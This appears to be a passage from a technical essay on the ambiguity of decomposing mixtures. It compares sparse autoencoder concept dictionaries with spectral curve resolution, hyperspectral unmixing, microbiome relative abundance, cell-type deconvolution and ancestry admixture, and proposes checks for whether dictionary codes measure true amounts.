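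*K-Deep Simplex* (Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues, 2023) instead favors nearby atoms by choosing the exact code for x with the smallest locality penalty. SpaDE later adopted this penalty.

Their theorem uses the Delaunay triangulation, which divides the hull into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) with atoms at their corners. The sphere through the corners of each simplex has no atoms inside it. If the atoms span all n dimensions and no n + 2 of them lie on the same sphere, the triangulation is unique. The penalty then selects the corners of the simplex that contains x.

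The corners of a square all lie on one circle, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa (2024), in *Locality Regularized Reconstruction*, prove that when all the atoms lie on one sphere, every exact code has the same penalty. We can see why by expanding the penalty for an exact code:

Σ z_i ‖x − d_i‖² = Σ z_i ‖d_i‖² − ‖x‖².

If every atom has length one, as is the usual convention, the right side is 1 − ‖x‖² for every exact code, so locality cannot be used to choose between exact codes.

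A small change in one atom can break the tie in either direction. If C moves 1 percent farther from A, the penalty for the centre favours B and D. If C moves 1 percent closer, the penalty favours A and C. Two training runs with almost identical atoms could therefore give the same activation completely different sets of concepts.

Even without such a switch, noise can change the shares substantially. Tasissa and colleagues bound the change in a code by the size of the noise divided by the smallest singular value of a matrix built from the active atoms. The bound applies only while the activation stays in the same simplex, and it is weak when the simplex is thin. For example, if two atoms on a line are 0.1 apart, an error of 0.05 in the activation changes their shares by 0.5.

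Locality also doesn't guarantee codes as sparse as those of most SAEs. Mueller and colleagues prove that at most n + 1 atoms are active for n-dimensional data, even when the reconstruction is only approximate. For 768-dimensional activations, this allows 769 active atoms. Codes can be much sparser when the data have a simpler structure. Tasissa and colleagues used 500 atoms for about 35,000 images of five handwritten digits, and most codes had five or fewer active atoms. Clustering based on the codes recovered the digits with 99 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the codes preserve which images are similar, but it doesn't test whether the individual shares are right.

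Choosing nearby atoms assumes that the concepts in a mixture lie close together. This is reasonable for points on a curved surface, where neighbouring atoms can approximate a small patch, but less reasonable for unrelated concepts that happen to occur together. Suppose one atom stands for French text, another stands for cooking, and a third lies halfway between them. An activation at the midpoint could be half French and half cooking, but a code chosen for either locality or sparsity would put all the weight on the third atom. The code would then show a single concept, French cooking, regardless of how the network computed the activation.

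SpaDE's training favours the same kind of solution. Hindupur and colleagues argue that an SAE's assumptions have to match the structure of the data, and they compare this with earlier results on when a model can recover the separate factors behind its data. If activations are sums of several mixtures, there may also be more than one way to divide them into those mixtures.

### Codes without a fixed sum

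Ordinary SAEs avoid only some of these problems. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses which dictionaries are optimal under the objective of a ReLU SAE with atoms of length one. Because a code's total can vary, the penalty on that total can favour one exact code over another.

The penalty also discourages atoms that are too far apart. Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has two atoms and no offset, and the activations point in directions between 30 and 60 degrees. With atoms at 0 and 90 degrees, an activation of length one at 45 degrees needs entries that sum to 1.41. With atoms at 30 and 60 degrees, the sum is only 1.04. The penalty therefore pulls the atoms towards the edges of the data. If no activation is pure, the atoms end up at mixtures, as in archetypal analysis.

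However, the ambiguity of the square can remain. The four atoms (±1, ±1, 1)/√3 have length one and form a square above the origin. Either pair of opposite corners reconstructs the activation (0, 0, 1), using 0.87 of each atom. The totals are equal, so the penalty doesn't determine which pair is used.

Adding atoms can also turn combinations into concepts. The code for the activation (1, 1) has a total of 2 with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1.41 with a single unit-length atom in the direction of the activation. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is large enough, one optimal solution gives every data point its own atom. Fewer atoms are enough when several data points lie on the same ray from the decoder offset. The objective may therefore produce more specific concepts in a larger dictionary, even if the network doesn't represent them separately.

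Dorrell also derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. It relates the angles between atoms to the values the other entries take while a given atom is inactive. An atom easily meets this condition if the other entries still cover their full range when it is inactive. This resembles the scattered condition, which also requires, for each atom, samples where it is inactive.

Hierarchical concepts fail Dorrell's condition. Every labrador is a dog, so an atom for labradors would never be active without the atom for dogs. An optimal dictionary can't contain both, but it can replace the general atom with one for dogs other than labradors. The amount of "dog" in a picture of a labrador would then be zero, although the picture shows a dog.

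Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found that no pair among 3,700 features violated the condition on the text dataset used for training. Some pairs violated it on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia articles, so the test can show when a dictionary doesn't suit new data. Passing the test doesn't prove that the concepts or their amounts are unique, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and two different dictionaries can both satisfy it.

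## Chemical mixtures: fractions and concentrations

In chemistry, a fixed sum can be a physical fact. Dye in a sealed flask may change form, but the total amount of dye stays the same. Chemists therefore often know what total their fractions refer to, and they can check those fractions with a second measurement.

### Splitting measured spectra

A spectrometer records how much light a sample absorbs at each of several hundred wavelengths. In a dilute solution, each substance absorbs in proportion to its concentration, and the contributions of different substances add up. Kałka and Turek (2021), in *Do Spectra Live in the Matrix?*, write the spectrum of a three-part mixture as

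x = c_A s_A + c_B s_B + c_C s_C,

where s_A is the spectrum of substance A at unit concentration and c_A is its concentration. The pure spectra correspond to the atoms of a dictionary and the concentrations to a code, whose entries are amounts.

If the pure spectra are known, least squares gives the concentrations. If both are unknown, multivariate curve resolution can estimate them from the spectra of many samples, such as samples from successive stages of a reaction. It looks for nonnegative pure spectra and concentrations that together reproduce all the measured spectra. The usual algorithm alternates between estimating the spectra and estimating the concentrations, much as archetypal analysis alternates between its two sets of unknowns. IUPAC's dictionary entry for *multivariate curve resolution* includes the caution that the results are not unique and depend on the starting values and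 constraints.

One reason is scale ambiguity. If we double a substance's spectrum and halve its concentration in every sample, the fit stays the same. Tauler (2001), in *Calculation of maximum and minimum band boundaries of feasible solutions*, points out that any factor works, as long as we multiply the spectrum and divide the concentrations by it. A chemist may therefore learn that a concentration tripled during an experiment, but not whether it rose from 1 to 3 units or from 2 to 6. Fixing SAE atoms at length one removes the same ambiguity.

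The other reason is that part of one spectrum can move into another if the concentrations change to compensate. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity, and the larger hulls in the previous section are an example of it.

### Closure as a mass balance

Closure removes the arbitrary scale by imposing a mass balance, the requirement that the concentrations in each sample add up to a known total. Suppose curve resolution finds that substance A has the values 4, 2 and 0 in three samples and substance B has 0, 1 and 2, all in arbitrary units. The true total is 1 in every sample. The first sample contains only A, so A's values must be multiplied by 0.25. The last contains only B, so B's values must be multiplied by 0.5. The middle sample then has 0.5 of each, which also adds up to 1.

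The middle sample provides a check because two factors have to satisfy three equations. If B's value there had been 1.4, the total would have been 1.2, and no pair of factors would have satisfied all three equations.

Closure does much less to reduce rotational ambiguity. For three substances, nine numbers describe every transformation from one exact solution to another. In *Tracking the Evolution of Single-Atom Catalysts for the CO2 Electrocatalytic Reduction*, a mass balance and normalized spectra reduce these nine unknowns to six. *Closure constraint in multivariate curve resolution* (2018) proves that closure has the same effect as other ways of normalizing the solution.

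In Tauler's simulation of a reaction between two species, for example, a range of concentration profiles fitted the data equally well, and the range was almost the same whether Tauler imposed closure or fixed the lengths of the spectra. It shrank to a single solution only when Tauler also specified that one species was absent at the start and the other at the end. The samples at the start and end are then the pure samples described in the previous section.

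The term "closure" can mislead. In the software used for *Multivariate Curve Resolution Alternating Least Squares Analysis*, a study of skin, it means giving all the spectra equal area, which constrains the atoms but not the sum of the concentrations.

### Open systems and invisible substances

Tauler writes that imposing closure gives incorrect solutions if the data aren't closed. A mass balance holds when no material counted in the total enters or leaves the system. Closure also requires the instrument to detect every form of that material.

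In one of Tauler's experiments, copper ions bind to chloride in water. The chloride concentration rises from 0 to 5 moles per litre over 20 samples, so chloride has no fixed total, but every sample contains the same amount of copper. Closure is therefore justified for the copper species, provided each contains exactly one copper ion.

*Influence of Transition-Metal Order on the Reaction Mechanism of LNMO Cathode Spinel* applies closure to X-ray spectra of a working battery, measured at energies where either nickel or manganese absorbs strongly. Closure suits these data because all the nickel in the beam contributes to the nickel spectra, whatever its chemical form, so the total is constant as long as no metal leaves the beam.

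Closure can fail undetected when a product absorbs no light. Suppose 9 units of A turn into 6 units of B and 3 units of C, and C is the product that absorbs no light. Halfway through, the flask contains 4.5 units of A, 3 of B and 1.5 of C. A chemist who doesn't know about C sets the total of A and B to 9, which gives 4.5 units of B halfway and 9 at the end. Every sample adds up and the fit is perfect, but all the amounts of B are 50 percent too high. The error doesn't show in the middle sample because C always forms in the same proportion to B. If C formed only late in the reaction, the totals would disagree.

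A growing bacterial culture violates both conditions. Vier, Wambach and colleagues (2017), in *Multivariate Curve Resolution and Carbon Balance Constraint to Unravel FTIR Spectra*, followed *E. coli* for about 50 hours with 264 infrared spectra. Glucose entered from a feed tank, carbon dioxide left with the exhaust gas, and sampling removed some of the liquid. The sampling probe kept out the cells, so the spectrometer couldn't detect the carbon in them. It would therefore have been wrong to assume a fixed total for the dissolved substances.

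Vier and colleagues instead balanced the carbon. They estimated the cell mass from the cloudiness of the culture and measured the feed and the exhaust gas. The ratio of carbon accounted for to carbon supplied should be close to one. They allowed ratios as low as 0.8, because undetected by-products can only lower the ratio, but none above 1.09.

Without this constraint, the glucose estimates were too high between hours 10 and 15, and the total carbon accounted for rose to almost 1.2 times the carbon supplied. The typical glucose error over the whole run was 0.48 grams per litre with the constraint, on a scale from 0 to 20. This is good evidence that a mass balance can work in an open system if researchers measure what crosses the boundary. However, Vier and colleagues also adjusted the upper limit between phases to compensate for sensor errors, so the balance depended partly on their judgement.

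They also tested a disturbance that affects all the substances at once. They covered only about half of the measuring crystal with a solution of known composition, to imitate a large air bubble, and estimated the concentrations with and without a spectrum for the bubble among the atoms. The sums and shares in this table follow from their concentrations, which are in grams per litre:

| | Glucose | Ammonium | Phosphate | Sum | Glucose share |
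|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known composition | 15 | 0.7 | 8 | 23.7 | 63% |
| Bubble left out of the model | 9.65 | 0 | 6.17 | 15.8 | 61% |
| Bubble included in the model | 15.63 | 0.52 | 7.70 | 23.9 | 66% |

Leaving out the bubble lowered the glucose estimate by more than a third but hardly changed the glucose share. The share alone would have been nearly right, but it would not have shown that a third of the total was missing. Ammonium disappeared from both the amounts and the shares.

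### The titration of N-methyl-6-oxyquinolone

A titration shows how much can remain undetermined even when the mass balance is correct. In *A chemometric study in the area of feasible solution*, Sawall, Schmode and colleagues (2018) added a very strong acid to the dye N-methyl-6-oxyquinolone and measured spectra at 401 wavelengths for 12 samples, including one without acid. As the acid concentration rises, some of the dye changes from its original form into dimers, in which two dye molecules share a proton. With more acid, the dimers split and all the dye ends up in a protonated form.

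Three patterns accounted for nearly all the variation in the spectra, which matches the number of chemical forms. Sawall and colleagues then computed the area of feasible solutions, a map of every nonnegative spectrum and concentration profile that belongs to some exact solution. Up to scale, the data nearly determined the spectra of the original and protonated forms and the concentration profiles of the original form and the dimer. But the dimer's spectrum and the protonated form's concentrations could vary considerably.

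This combination seems odd, since the dimer has a well-determined profile and a poorly determined spectrum. Let c_1, c_2 and c_3 be the concentrations of the original form, the dimer and the protonated form, with spectra s_1, s_2 and s_3. If s_1 and s_3 are known, we can choose a vector u that is perpendicular to both. For the spectrum x of any sample,

u·x = c_2 (u·s_2).

The last factor is the same in every sample, so u·x rises and falls with the dimer's concentration. But the factor is unknown because s_2 is unknown, so u·x doesn't determine the actual concentration.

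The mass balance ought to supply the missing scale. Each dimer contains two dye molecules, so it counts twice:

c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3 = c_0,

where c_0 is the initial dye concentration, about 0.00098 moles per litre. Sawall and colleagues chose the scales that satisfied this equation as closely as possible. The protonated form then reached c_0 at the highest acid concentration, as expected, but the dimer's amount was still ambiguous. Different solutions satisfied the mass balance about equally well.

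A short calculation shows why. Multiply every dimer concentration by a factor m, and subtract 2(m − 1)c_2 from the concentration of the protonated form. The total doesn't change:

c_1 + 2mc_2 + c_3 − 2(m − 1)c_2 = c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3 = c_0.

The fit also stays the same if the dimer's spectrum becomes [s_2 + 2(m − 1)s_3]/m. For example, if the original form, the dimers and the protonated form contain 40, 40 and 20 percent of the dye, setting m = 1.1 changes the shares to 40, 44 and 16 percent. Both solutions are closed and equally accurate, and only the requirement that concentrations and spectra be nonnegative limits m.

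Sawall and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with two kinds of extra information. The first sample contained no acid, so they took its spectrum as the pure spectrum of the original form, and they took the last measured spectrum as that of the protonated form. This fixed the shape of the dimer's profile, but they had no pure sample of the dimer. They then used fluorescence measurements to determine the concentration profiles of the other two forms. With these fixed, only one dimer spectrum fits the data, and the mass balance determines the amount of dimer in each sample.

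To check the result, they fitted a model of the reaction to the concentration profiles. The profiles differed from the model by about 9 to 10 percent, compared with 20 to 24 percent for a method that used the two end spectra but not the fluorescence data. This supports the solution but does not independently confirm it, because they assumed that neither step of the reaction runs backwards and nobody measured the dimer on its own.

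### Ground cover in a pixel

In remote sensing, a hyperspectral camera records the light from each pixel in a hundred or more wavelength bands, and a pixel may cover several materials. Spectral unmixing estimates the fraction of each material, usually from a set of reference spectra e_k. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) defines the weight a_k as the fraction of the pixel's area that material k occupies. Areas can't be negative, so neither can the weights, and the weights sum to one if the list of materials is complete.

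The standard method is fully constrained least squares. For a pixel with spectrum x, it minimizes

‖x − Σ a_k e_k‖², with a_k ≥ 0 and Σ a_k = 1.

*Spectral Variability Augmented Sparse Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images* (2021) describes a simple way to make the fractions sum to one by adding an artificial band to the pixel and to every reference spectrum. If the band has the value δ everywhere, it adds δ²(1 − Σ a_k)² to the squared error. A large δ keeps the sum very close to one, while a small δ lets it deviate when that fits the data better.

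It may be reasonable for the fractions to sum to less than one. According to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, researchers sometimes expect this because the algorithm may not account for every material. The overview leaves open whether relaxing the sum-to-one constraint is better than treating the missing material as part of the model's error.

Shadow can make the fractions wrong even when every material is on the list. Suppose soil reflects 0.4 and 0.6 of the light in two bands, and water reflects 0.1 and 0.05. A pixel of pure soil at half brightness has the values 0.2 and 0.3. Fully constrained least squares fits it as 43 percent soil and 57 percent water, because the only way to make the mixture darker is to add more of the darker material. The reconstruction is off by less than 0.03 in each band, so the mistake is hard to detect from the reconstruction error.

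One remedy is to add a shade component, a reference spectrum at or near zero that serves as a slack atom. The dark pixel then becomes half soil and half shade, and removing the shade and rescaling gives pure soil. But the share of shade can't be negative, so a sun-facing slope brighter than the reference spectra still has no exact code.

The other remedy is a free scale factor s for each pixel:

x = s Σ a_k e_k.

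*A Two-step Linear Mixing Model for Unmixing under Hyperspectral Variability* (Haijen, Koirala and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which drops the sum-to-one constraint and finds the best nonnegative weights. The weights sum to the scale factor s, and dividing each weight by s gives the fractions. The half-lit soil gets the weights 0.5 and 0, so s is 0.5 and the fraction of soil is one. A sunlit slope has a scale factor above one. *Spectral Unmixing* (2019) derives such scale factors from a physical model of how surfaces reflect light, under simplifying assumptions.

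The procedure gives correct fractions only if the reference spectra have the right brightness relative to each other. Suppose a pixel is half soil and half water, but the soil spectrum comes from a sunny slope and is twice as bright as it should be. The weights are then 0.25 for soil and 0.5 for water, which gives fractions of 33 and 67 percent. Haijen and colleagues therefore give each reference spectrum one correction factor for the whole image. A more flexible model has a separate factor for every material in every pixel. There, only the product of factor and fraction affects the fit, so separating the two requires further assumptions.

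Sumanasekara, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preprocessing Algorithm Leveraging Geometric Modeling for Scale Correction in Hyperspectral Images* that, even with a single brightness factor per pixel, many sets of factors explain an image equally well but give different fractions when both the factors and the pure spectra are unknown. They choose among these sets by assuming that the average brightness factor doesn't depend on which materials a pixel contains. The assumption would fail if, say, the trees in an image grew mostly on shaded slopes.

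They estimated each pixel's factor, divided the pixel by it, and then ran standard unmixing methods. For fully constrained least squares, the typical error in the fractions fell from 0.207 to 0.007 on a synthetic image whose brightness they had varied artificially, partly because that image followed their model exactly. On two real images, the error fell from 0.250 to 0.083 (Urban) and from 0.323 to 0.253 (Samson). But on Samson, the correction raised the error of SUnSAL, a sparse unmixing method, from 0.217 to 0.245.

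Many unmixing networks ignore brightness by comparing only the angle between the measured and rebuilt spectra. Sumanasekara and colleagues explain that reference spectra with the right directions but the wrong lengths then fit perfectly and still give wrong fractions. Cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions would have the same weakness.

### A test for model dictionaries

For a model dictionary, the first part of the test is whether there is a conserved total. A sparsemax code sums to one by construction, so its sum is no evidence of this. Researchers could instead fit nonnegative codes with no fixed total and look for one positive factor m_i per atom that makes

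Σ m_i z_i

the same for every activation. This is the middle-sample check with more substances. A dictionary with thousands of atoms could pass it by chance on a small dataset, so the factors should come from one set of activations and the check from another. If the total varies from token to token, as brightness varies from pixel to pixel, the researchers can store it alongside the shares.

A constant total would still need an interpretation. In the titration, the total is the number of dye molecules, so a dimer counts twice. In an image, it is the area of a pixel. For a model dictionary, researchers would similarly need to explain what one unit of each atom represents.

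The second part is whether the dictionary covers everything in the total. The DINOv2 dictionary leaves up to 12 percent of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance may come from concepts it lacks. Shares computed from its codes would be shares of only what it reconstructs. Even a dictionary with low error could lack a concept, because a concept that always accompanies another can be included in the other's atom, as the invisible product C was included in the amounts of B. To find the missing concept, researchers would need inputs in which the two occur separately.

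## Relative and absolute abundance in genomics

Unlike chemists, who can often say which total their fractions refer to, biologists who sequence DNA usually can't, because the capacity of the sequencing machine sets the total. They have drawn wrong conclusions from fractions about which microbes multiply in a disease, how common a cell type is in a tissue, and where a population's ancestors came from. The tests they developed in response can be adapted to concept dictionaries.

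### Two microbes and one ratio

To find out which bacteria live in a sample, researchers extract its DNA, copy part of it and sequence the copies. A sequencing machine produces only a limited number of these sequenced fragments, called reads. Gloor and colleagues compare this to tigers and ladybugs competing for a fixed number of slots. In the wild, a few more ladybugs don't affect the number of tigers, but when every slot is full, each new ladybug displaces a tiger or another ladybug. We can use the number of reads to judge how precise the estimated shares are, but not to work out how many bacteria the sample contained.

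Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, illustrate the problem with two kinds of microbe, orange and blue. They are equally common before a treatment, and afterwards orange is twice as common as blue. It is tempting to conclude that orange increased and blue decreased, but as with Aitchison's planter, several histories lead to the same shares. Starting with 100 cells of each, three of them are:

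| History | Orange cells | Blue cells | Total | Orange share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange quadruples, blue doubles | 400 | 200 | 600 | 67% |
| Orange stays the same, blue halves | 100 | 50 | 150 | 67% |
| Orange halves, blue falls to a quarter | 50 | 25 | 75 | 67% |

Let a_i be the amount of microbe i, s_i its share and T the total, with primes for the values after treatment. Then

log(s_i′/s_i) = log(a_i′/a_i) − log(T′/T).

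The last term is unknown but the same for every microbe, so the shares rank the microbes correctly from the largest relative increase to the largest relative decrease. They don't show where zero is in this ranking, so a microbe in the middle may have increased, decreased or stayed the same.

Morton and colleagues propose two ways to work with this limitation. One is to rank the microbes by their change and interpret only the ranking. The other is to choose one microbe as a reference and report the log-ratio of the others to it, which cancels the total. They call the reference a "reference frame", by analogy with physics, where an object's velocity depends on what we measure it against.

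Both methods were tested on 32 saliva samples that volunteers gave before and after brushing their teeth. Each volunteer collected saliva for exactly five minutes, and a flow cytometer counted the cells. As a share of all bacteria, *Actinomyces* increased after brushing and *Haemophilus* decreased, both with p = 0.002. In absolute counts, only *Haemophilus* changed significantly, and only just (p = 0.048). The share of *Actinomyces* rose because other bacteria were lost. *Actinomyces* anchors the bacterial film to the tooth, while *Haemophilus* lives at the film's edge, where a brush can easily remove it.

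Across all the microbes, the p-values from shares and from absolute counts had a rank correlation of only 0.09. When Morton and colleagues used ratios to *Actinomyces* instead, the correlation was 1.0. This perfect agreement follows from the arithmetic, because the total cancels from the ratio whatever its value. The experiment's contribution is to show how unreliable the shares were without a reference.

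The result also depends on the reference. ANCOM, another program based on ratios, reported a change in *Veillonella* that the cell counts didn't support, and Morton and colleagues attribute the error to its choice of reference. A third program, ALDEx2, found no changes. Morton and colleagues regard this as contradicting the cell counts, but ALDEx2 uses centred log-ratios, so it can't detect a loss that affects every microbe equally.

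Comparing shares can miss real changes as well as suggest false ones. In a study of 20 people with atopic dermatitis, a skin disease, the share of the yeast *Malassezia globosa* didn't differ significantly between inflamed and recovered skin. But the ratio of the yeast to the bacterium *P. acnes* was significantly higher in inflamed skin, and its correlation with disease severity was 0.67. A second dataset confirmed the higher ratio. The ratio would also rise if *P. acnes* became rarer and the yeast stayed the same, so this is evidence of a change in their balance, not necessarily of yeast growth.

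### Microbial load in Crohn's disease

Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, is a well-known medical example. In *Quantitative microbiome profiling links gut community variation to microbial load*, Vandeputte, Kathagen and colleagues (2017) sequenced stool samples and also measured microbial load, the number of microbial cells per gram of stool. They identified load as a key driver of the differences in patients with Crohn's disease. The disease was associated with a type of gut community with a high share of *Bacteroides* and a low cell count.

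*Methods in Nutrition & Gut Microbiome Research* (Hughes, Frankenfeld and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 2022 meeting at which Vandeputte explained how relative abundance can mislead. In Crohn's disease, the share of *Bacteroides* suggests that it multiplies, but absolute counts show that the total falls and *Bacteroides* doesn't grow. For example, suppose a gram of healthy stool contains 100 billion cells, 20 billion of them *Bacteroides*. If the total falls to 40 billion and *Bacteroides* stays at 20 billion, its share rises from 20 to 50 percent. A treatment against *Bacteroides* would then target a microbe whose numbers haven't increased.

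Converting shares to amounts takes two extra measurements, the sample's weight and the number of cells in it. Flow cytometry counts the cells directly, but it is laborious, and clumps distort the count. Alternatively, researchers can add a known quantity of foreign DNA before extraction. If 1,000 added molecules produce 100 reads, each read stands for about ten molecules. The right dose is hard to judge, and Hughes and colleagues report that the added DNA can take up 20 to 80 percent of the sequencing.

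The load alone can also be informative. *Viable gut bacterial metrics associated with intestinal eubiosis and dysbiosis* (2026) reports lower loads in patients with active ulcerative colitis than in healthy adults or patients with inactive disease. The groups didn't differ significantly in Shannon diversity, which depends only on the shares.

Researchers now sometimes estimate microbial load instead of measuring it. *Multi-cohort metagenomics reveals strain functional heterogeneity and demonstrates fecal microbial load correction* (2025) used a program that predicts load from species' shares, and found that correcting for the predicted load improved models for diagnosing colorectal cancer. The prediction contains no information about a sample beyond what is in its shares, but it is useful because the program learned from other samples how load and composition are related. This only works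 if the total depends on the composition, and Girrbach and Akata's topic model of SAE codes assumes that it doesn't.

Adding the total to an analysis also has a drawback. *Interpreting UniFrac with absolute abundance* (Pendleton and Schmidt, 2026) studies measures of how different two microbial communities are. One common measure, Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, adds up the differences between the two communities and divides by their combined total. If two samples have identical proportions but one has 100 times as many cells, the dissimilarity is 0 when computed from proportions and 99/101, or about 0.98, when computed from amounts.

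Pendleton and Schmidt compared measures based on absolute amounts with measures based on shares, using four real datasets. Amounts were best for separating groups of samples from the mouse gut and from a lake, while shares worked better for cooling water from a nuclear reactor. Their own measure also accounts for how closely related the microbes are. When made as sensitive as possible to total cell count, it measured almost only the difference in that count. They therefore recommend choosing how much weight to give total cell count according to the hypothesis. Someone who compares SAE codes by distance faces the same choice, because a few activations with large totals could dominate the result.

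The toothbrushing experiment suggests a way to check whether a concept in a dictionary became stronger between two sets of activations, such as those from a model before and after fine-tuning. A researcher can compute the concept's amount and share in each set. If its share rises while its amount stays the same or falls, the other concepts must have weakened overall. If only shares are available, the researcher can choose a reference concept and report changes relative to it, using activations where both concepts are present.

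### Cell types in a tissue sample

A tissue sample contains many cell types, and sequencing its RNA measures them all together. Biologists estimate its composition by deconvolution, which models the sample's gene activity as a mixture of profiles, one for each cell type. These profiles correspond to the atoms of a dictionary.

CIBERSORT, a widely used deconvolution program, has profiles for 22 types of immune cell. Its relative mode gives shares that sum to one over these types, regardless of how much of the tissue is immune cells. Its absolute mode multiplies the shares by an estimate of the sample's total immune content. Any nonnegative code can be split into a total and shares in the same way. xCell gives a third kind of score, based on how active a cell type's characteristic genes are, without fitting a mixture.

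Marderstein, Uppal and colleagues (2020) compared the three scores in *Demographic and genetic factors influence the abundance of infiltrating immune cells* by making 90 artificial samples with a known composition. They took most of the reads from a colon or skin sample with very few immune cells, and 5 to 20 percent from two kinds of immune cell, CD4+ and CD8+ T cells. They then correlated each score with the cell type's true share of the whole sample and with its true share of the immune cells.

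Relative and absolute abundance can differ considerably. Suppose CD4+ cells make up 10 percent of each of two samples. The only other immune cells are CD8+ cells, which are absent from the first sample and make up 10 percent of the second. CD4+ cells are then 100 percent of the immune cells in the first sample but 50 percent in the second.

As expected, the relative mode was more accurate for shares of the immune cells, and the absolute mode was more accurate for shares of the whole sample. The correlations for both modes were between 0.64 and 0.90. For xCell, the correlations with shares of the whole sample were 0.90 for CD4+ cells and 0.96 for CD8+ cells, but the correlations with shares of the immune cells were only 0.65 and 0.45. A score can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which total the evaluation uses. The evaluation of the absolute mode also used shares, with the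 whole sample as the total.

The choice between relative and absolute scores also affected results on real tissue. Marderstein and colleagues applied the scores to 11,141 samples from 46 human tissues and looked for genetic variants associated with immune cell abundance. Of the 189 combinations of tissue and cell type they tested, 15 were significant with the relative mode, 16 with the absolute mode and 16 with xCell, but few were significant with more than one score. Combining the statistical evidence from all three raised the number to 31. This makes the search more sensitive, but the scores measure different things, so we can't tell from a combined result whether a variant affects the number of cells or only their share.

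### Ranking samples and ranking cell types

In *Community assessment of methods to deconvolve cellular composition from bulk gene expression*, White, de Reyniès and colleagues (2024) report a community challenge that tested six published methods and 22 new ones on 96 laboratory mixtures and 140 simulated ones, all with known proportions. For each cell type, they correlated the predicted proportions with the true ones across samples. The median correlation over all methods was 0.75 for eight broad cell types and 0.61 for 14 narrower ones.

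They also tested whether the methods could rank the cell types within one sample, and this worked less well. A method that always doubles its score for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, still ranks samples correctly by their neutrophils, but within a sample it may rank neutrophils above a more common cell type. Some methods aren't designed to compare cell types within a sample, because their scores for different cell types have no common unit.

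White and colleagues also measured spillover, the score a method gives a cell type in a pure sample of another type. For memory CD4+ T cells, which resemble several other T cells, the median spillover was 21 percent, compared with about 5 percent for neutrophils. The most sensitive method could detect memory CD4+ T cells only when they made up at least 22 percent of a mixture, while the best methods could detect neutrophils below 0.2 percent. An entry of 0.1 would therefore be good evidence that neutrophils are present, but almost no evidence that memory CD4+ T cells are.

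Another difficulty is that a tissue may contain cells for which the method has no profile. The methods EPIC and quanTIseq allow for this by requiring the weights to sum to at most one, so the unused weight acts as a slack atom. Methods that score each cell type independently don't need a complete list of cell types.

### Cells of different sizes

Even a perfect decomposition of the RNA can give the wrong proportions of cells, because large cells contain more RNA. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CSsingle*, demonstrate this with mixtures of two laboratory cell lines, HEK and Jurkat. A HEK cell contains about six to seven times as much RNA as a Jurkat cell. In a mixture with equal numbers of both, HEK cells would supply at least 86 percent of the RNA. If r_j is the share of the RNA from cell type j and c_j is the RNA content of one such cell, the share of the cells is

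x_j = (r_j/c_j) / Σ_k (r_k/c_k).

None of the ten existing methods that Shen and colleagues tried on these mixtures recovered the true proportions. Those that assumed equal RNA per cell consistently overestimated the proportion of HEK cells. CSsingle, their own method, estimates c_j from artificial RNA that researchers add in known quantities, and its estimated proportions were accurate.

The two evaluations described earlier would not have revealed this bias. Marderstein and colleagues defined the true composition by shares of reads, and White and colleagues mixed RNA instead of whole cells. Both evaluations tested whether a method can separate the signals, but not whether the signals are proportional to the number of cells.

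The bias matters for blood tests. In samples from 12 healthy adults, most methods underestimated neutrophils and overestimated monocytes, another type of white blood cell. Shen and colleagues also tracked the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, which doctors associate with the severity of the disease, in volunteers infected with influenza. The existing methods' ratios had correlations above 0.8 with the laboratory values but were too low every day. The correlation can be high despite such an error because multiplying every ratio by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. For the same reason, a researcher can tell whether the ratio doubled from one day to the next without knowing the cell sizes.

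When no artificial RNA is available, CSsingle estimates the sizes from the pattern of errors in the fit. On the blood samples, the resulting proportions had a correlation of 0.98 with direct cell counts. As with the brightness factors in remote sensing, the fit depends only on the product of size and proportion, so this agreement is better evidence for the estimated sizes than the quality of the fit is.

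Researchers who test SAE entries on activations with known amounts of each concept could also measure spillover and detection limits by adding known multiples of one atom to real activations. The entry's values on activations without the concept would measure spillover from similar atoms. Gradually increasing the added amount would show the smallest amount that can be distinguished from this background. An atom that passes these tests can be used to rank activations by its concept. Ranking several concepts within an activation also requires a common unit for their atoms.

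### Different histories behind the same ancestry shares

In population genetics, ancestry shares are often easier to estimate than to interpret. The programs STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE describe each person's genome as a mixture of K ancestral populations. They estimate how common each genetic variant was in each population and what share of each person's ancestry comes from each one. Researchers usually display these shares as a bar for each person, with one colour for each population.

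*A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* (Lawson, van Dorp and Falush, 2018) begins with African Americans, a case where the model works well. West Africans and Europeans lived largely apart for thousands of years, and their descendants mixed in the Americas within the last few hundred. STRUCTURE estimates that African Americans have an average of 18 percent European ancestry, and Lawson and colleagues consider its ancestry estimates reasonably accurate. Many populations have more complicated histories, but STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE still produce bar plots for them.

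To show what can go wrong, Lawson and colleagues simulated 13 populations under three histories. They focus on one population, P2, and three others related to it:

- **Recent admixture.** P2 is a recent mixture of 50 percent P1, 35 percent P3 and 15 percent P4.
- **Ghost admixture.** P2 is half P1 and half a "ghost" population that nobody sampled, whose closest relative is P3.
- **Recent bottleneck.** P2 isn't a mixture. P1 and P2 separated recently, and P1 then shrank to a small number of people, so chance made its genetic variants unusual.

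ADMIXTURE produced almost identical bar plots for all three histories, each showing P2 as a mixture of P1, P3 and P4. This is correct only for the first history. In the second, the program has no component for the ghost population, so it substitutes the populations most closely related to the ghost. P3 gets a larger share than P4 because it is a closer relative, although neither contributed to P2. In the third, the program treats P1's unusual variants as a separate ancestral population and assigns part of P2's ancestry to it because P2 has some of those variants.

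The ghost history is especially relevant to concept dictionaries. The share of about one half for P1 is right, and the other half does come from elsewhere, but the components that make up that half are misnamed. More data from the same populations wouldn't correct this, because the missing population still wouldn't be among them.

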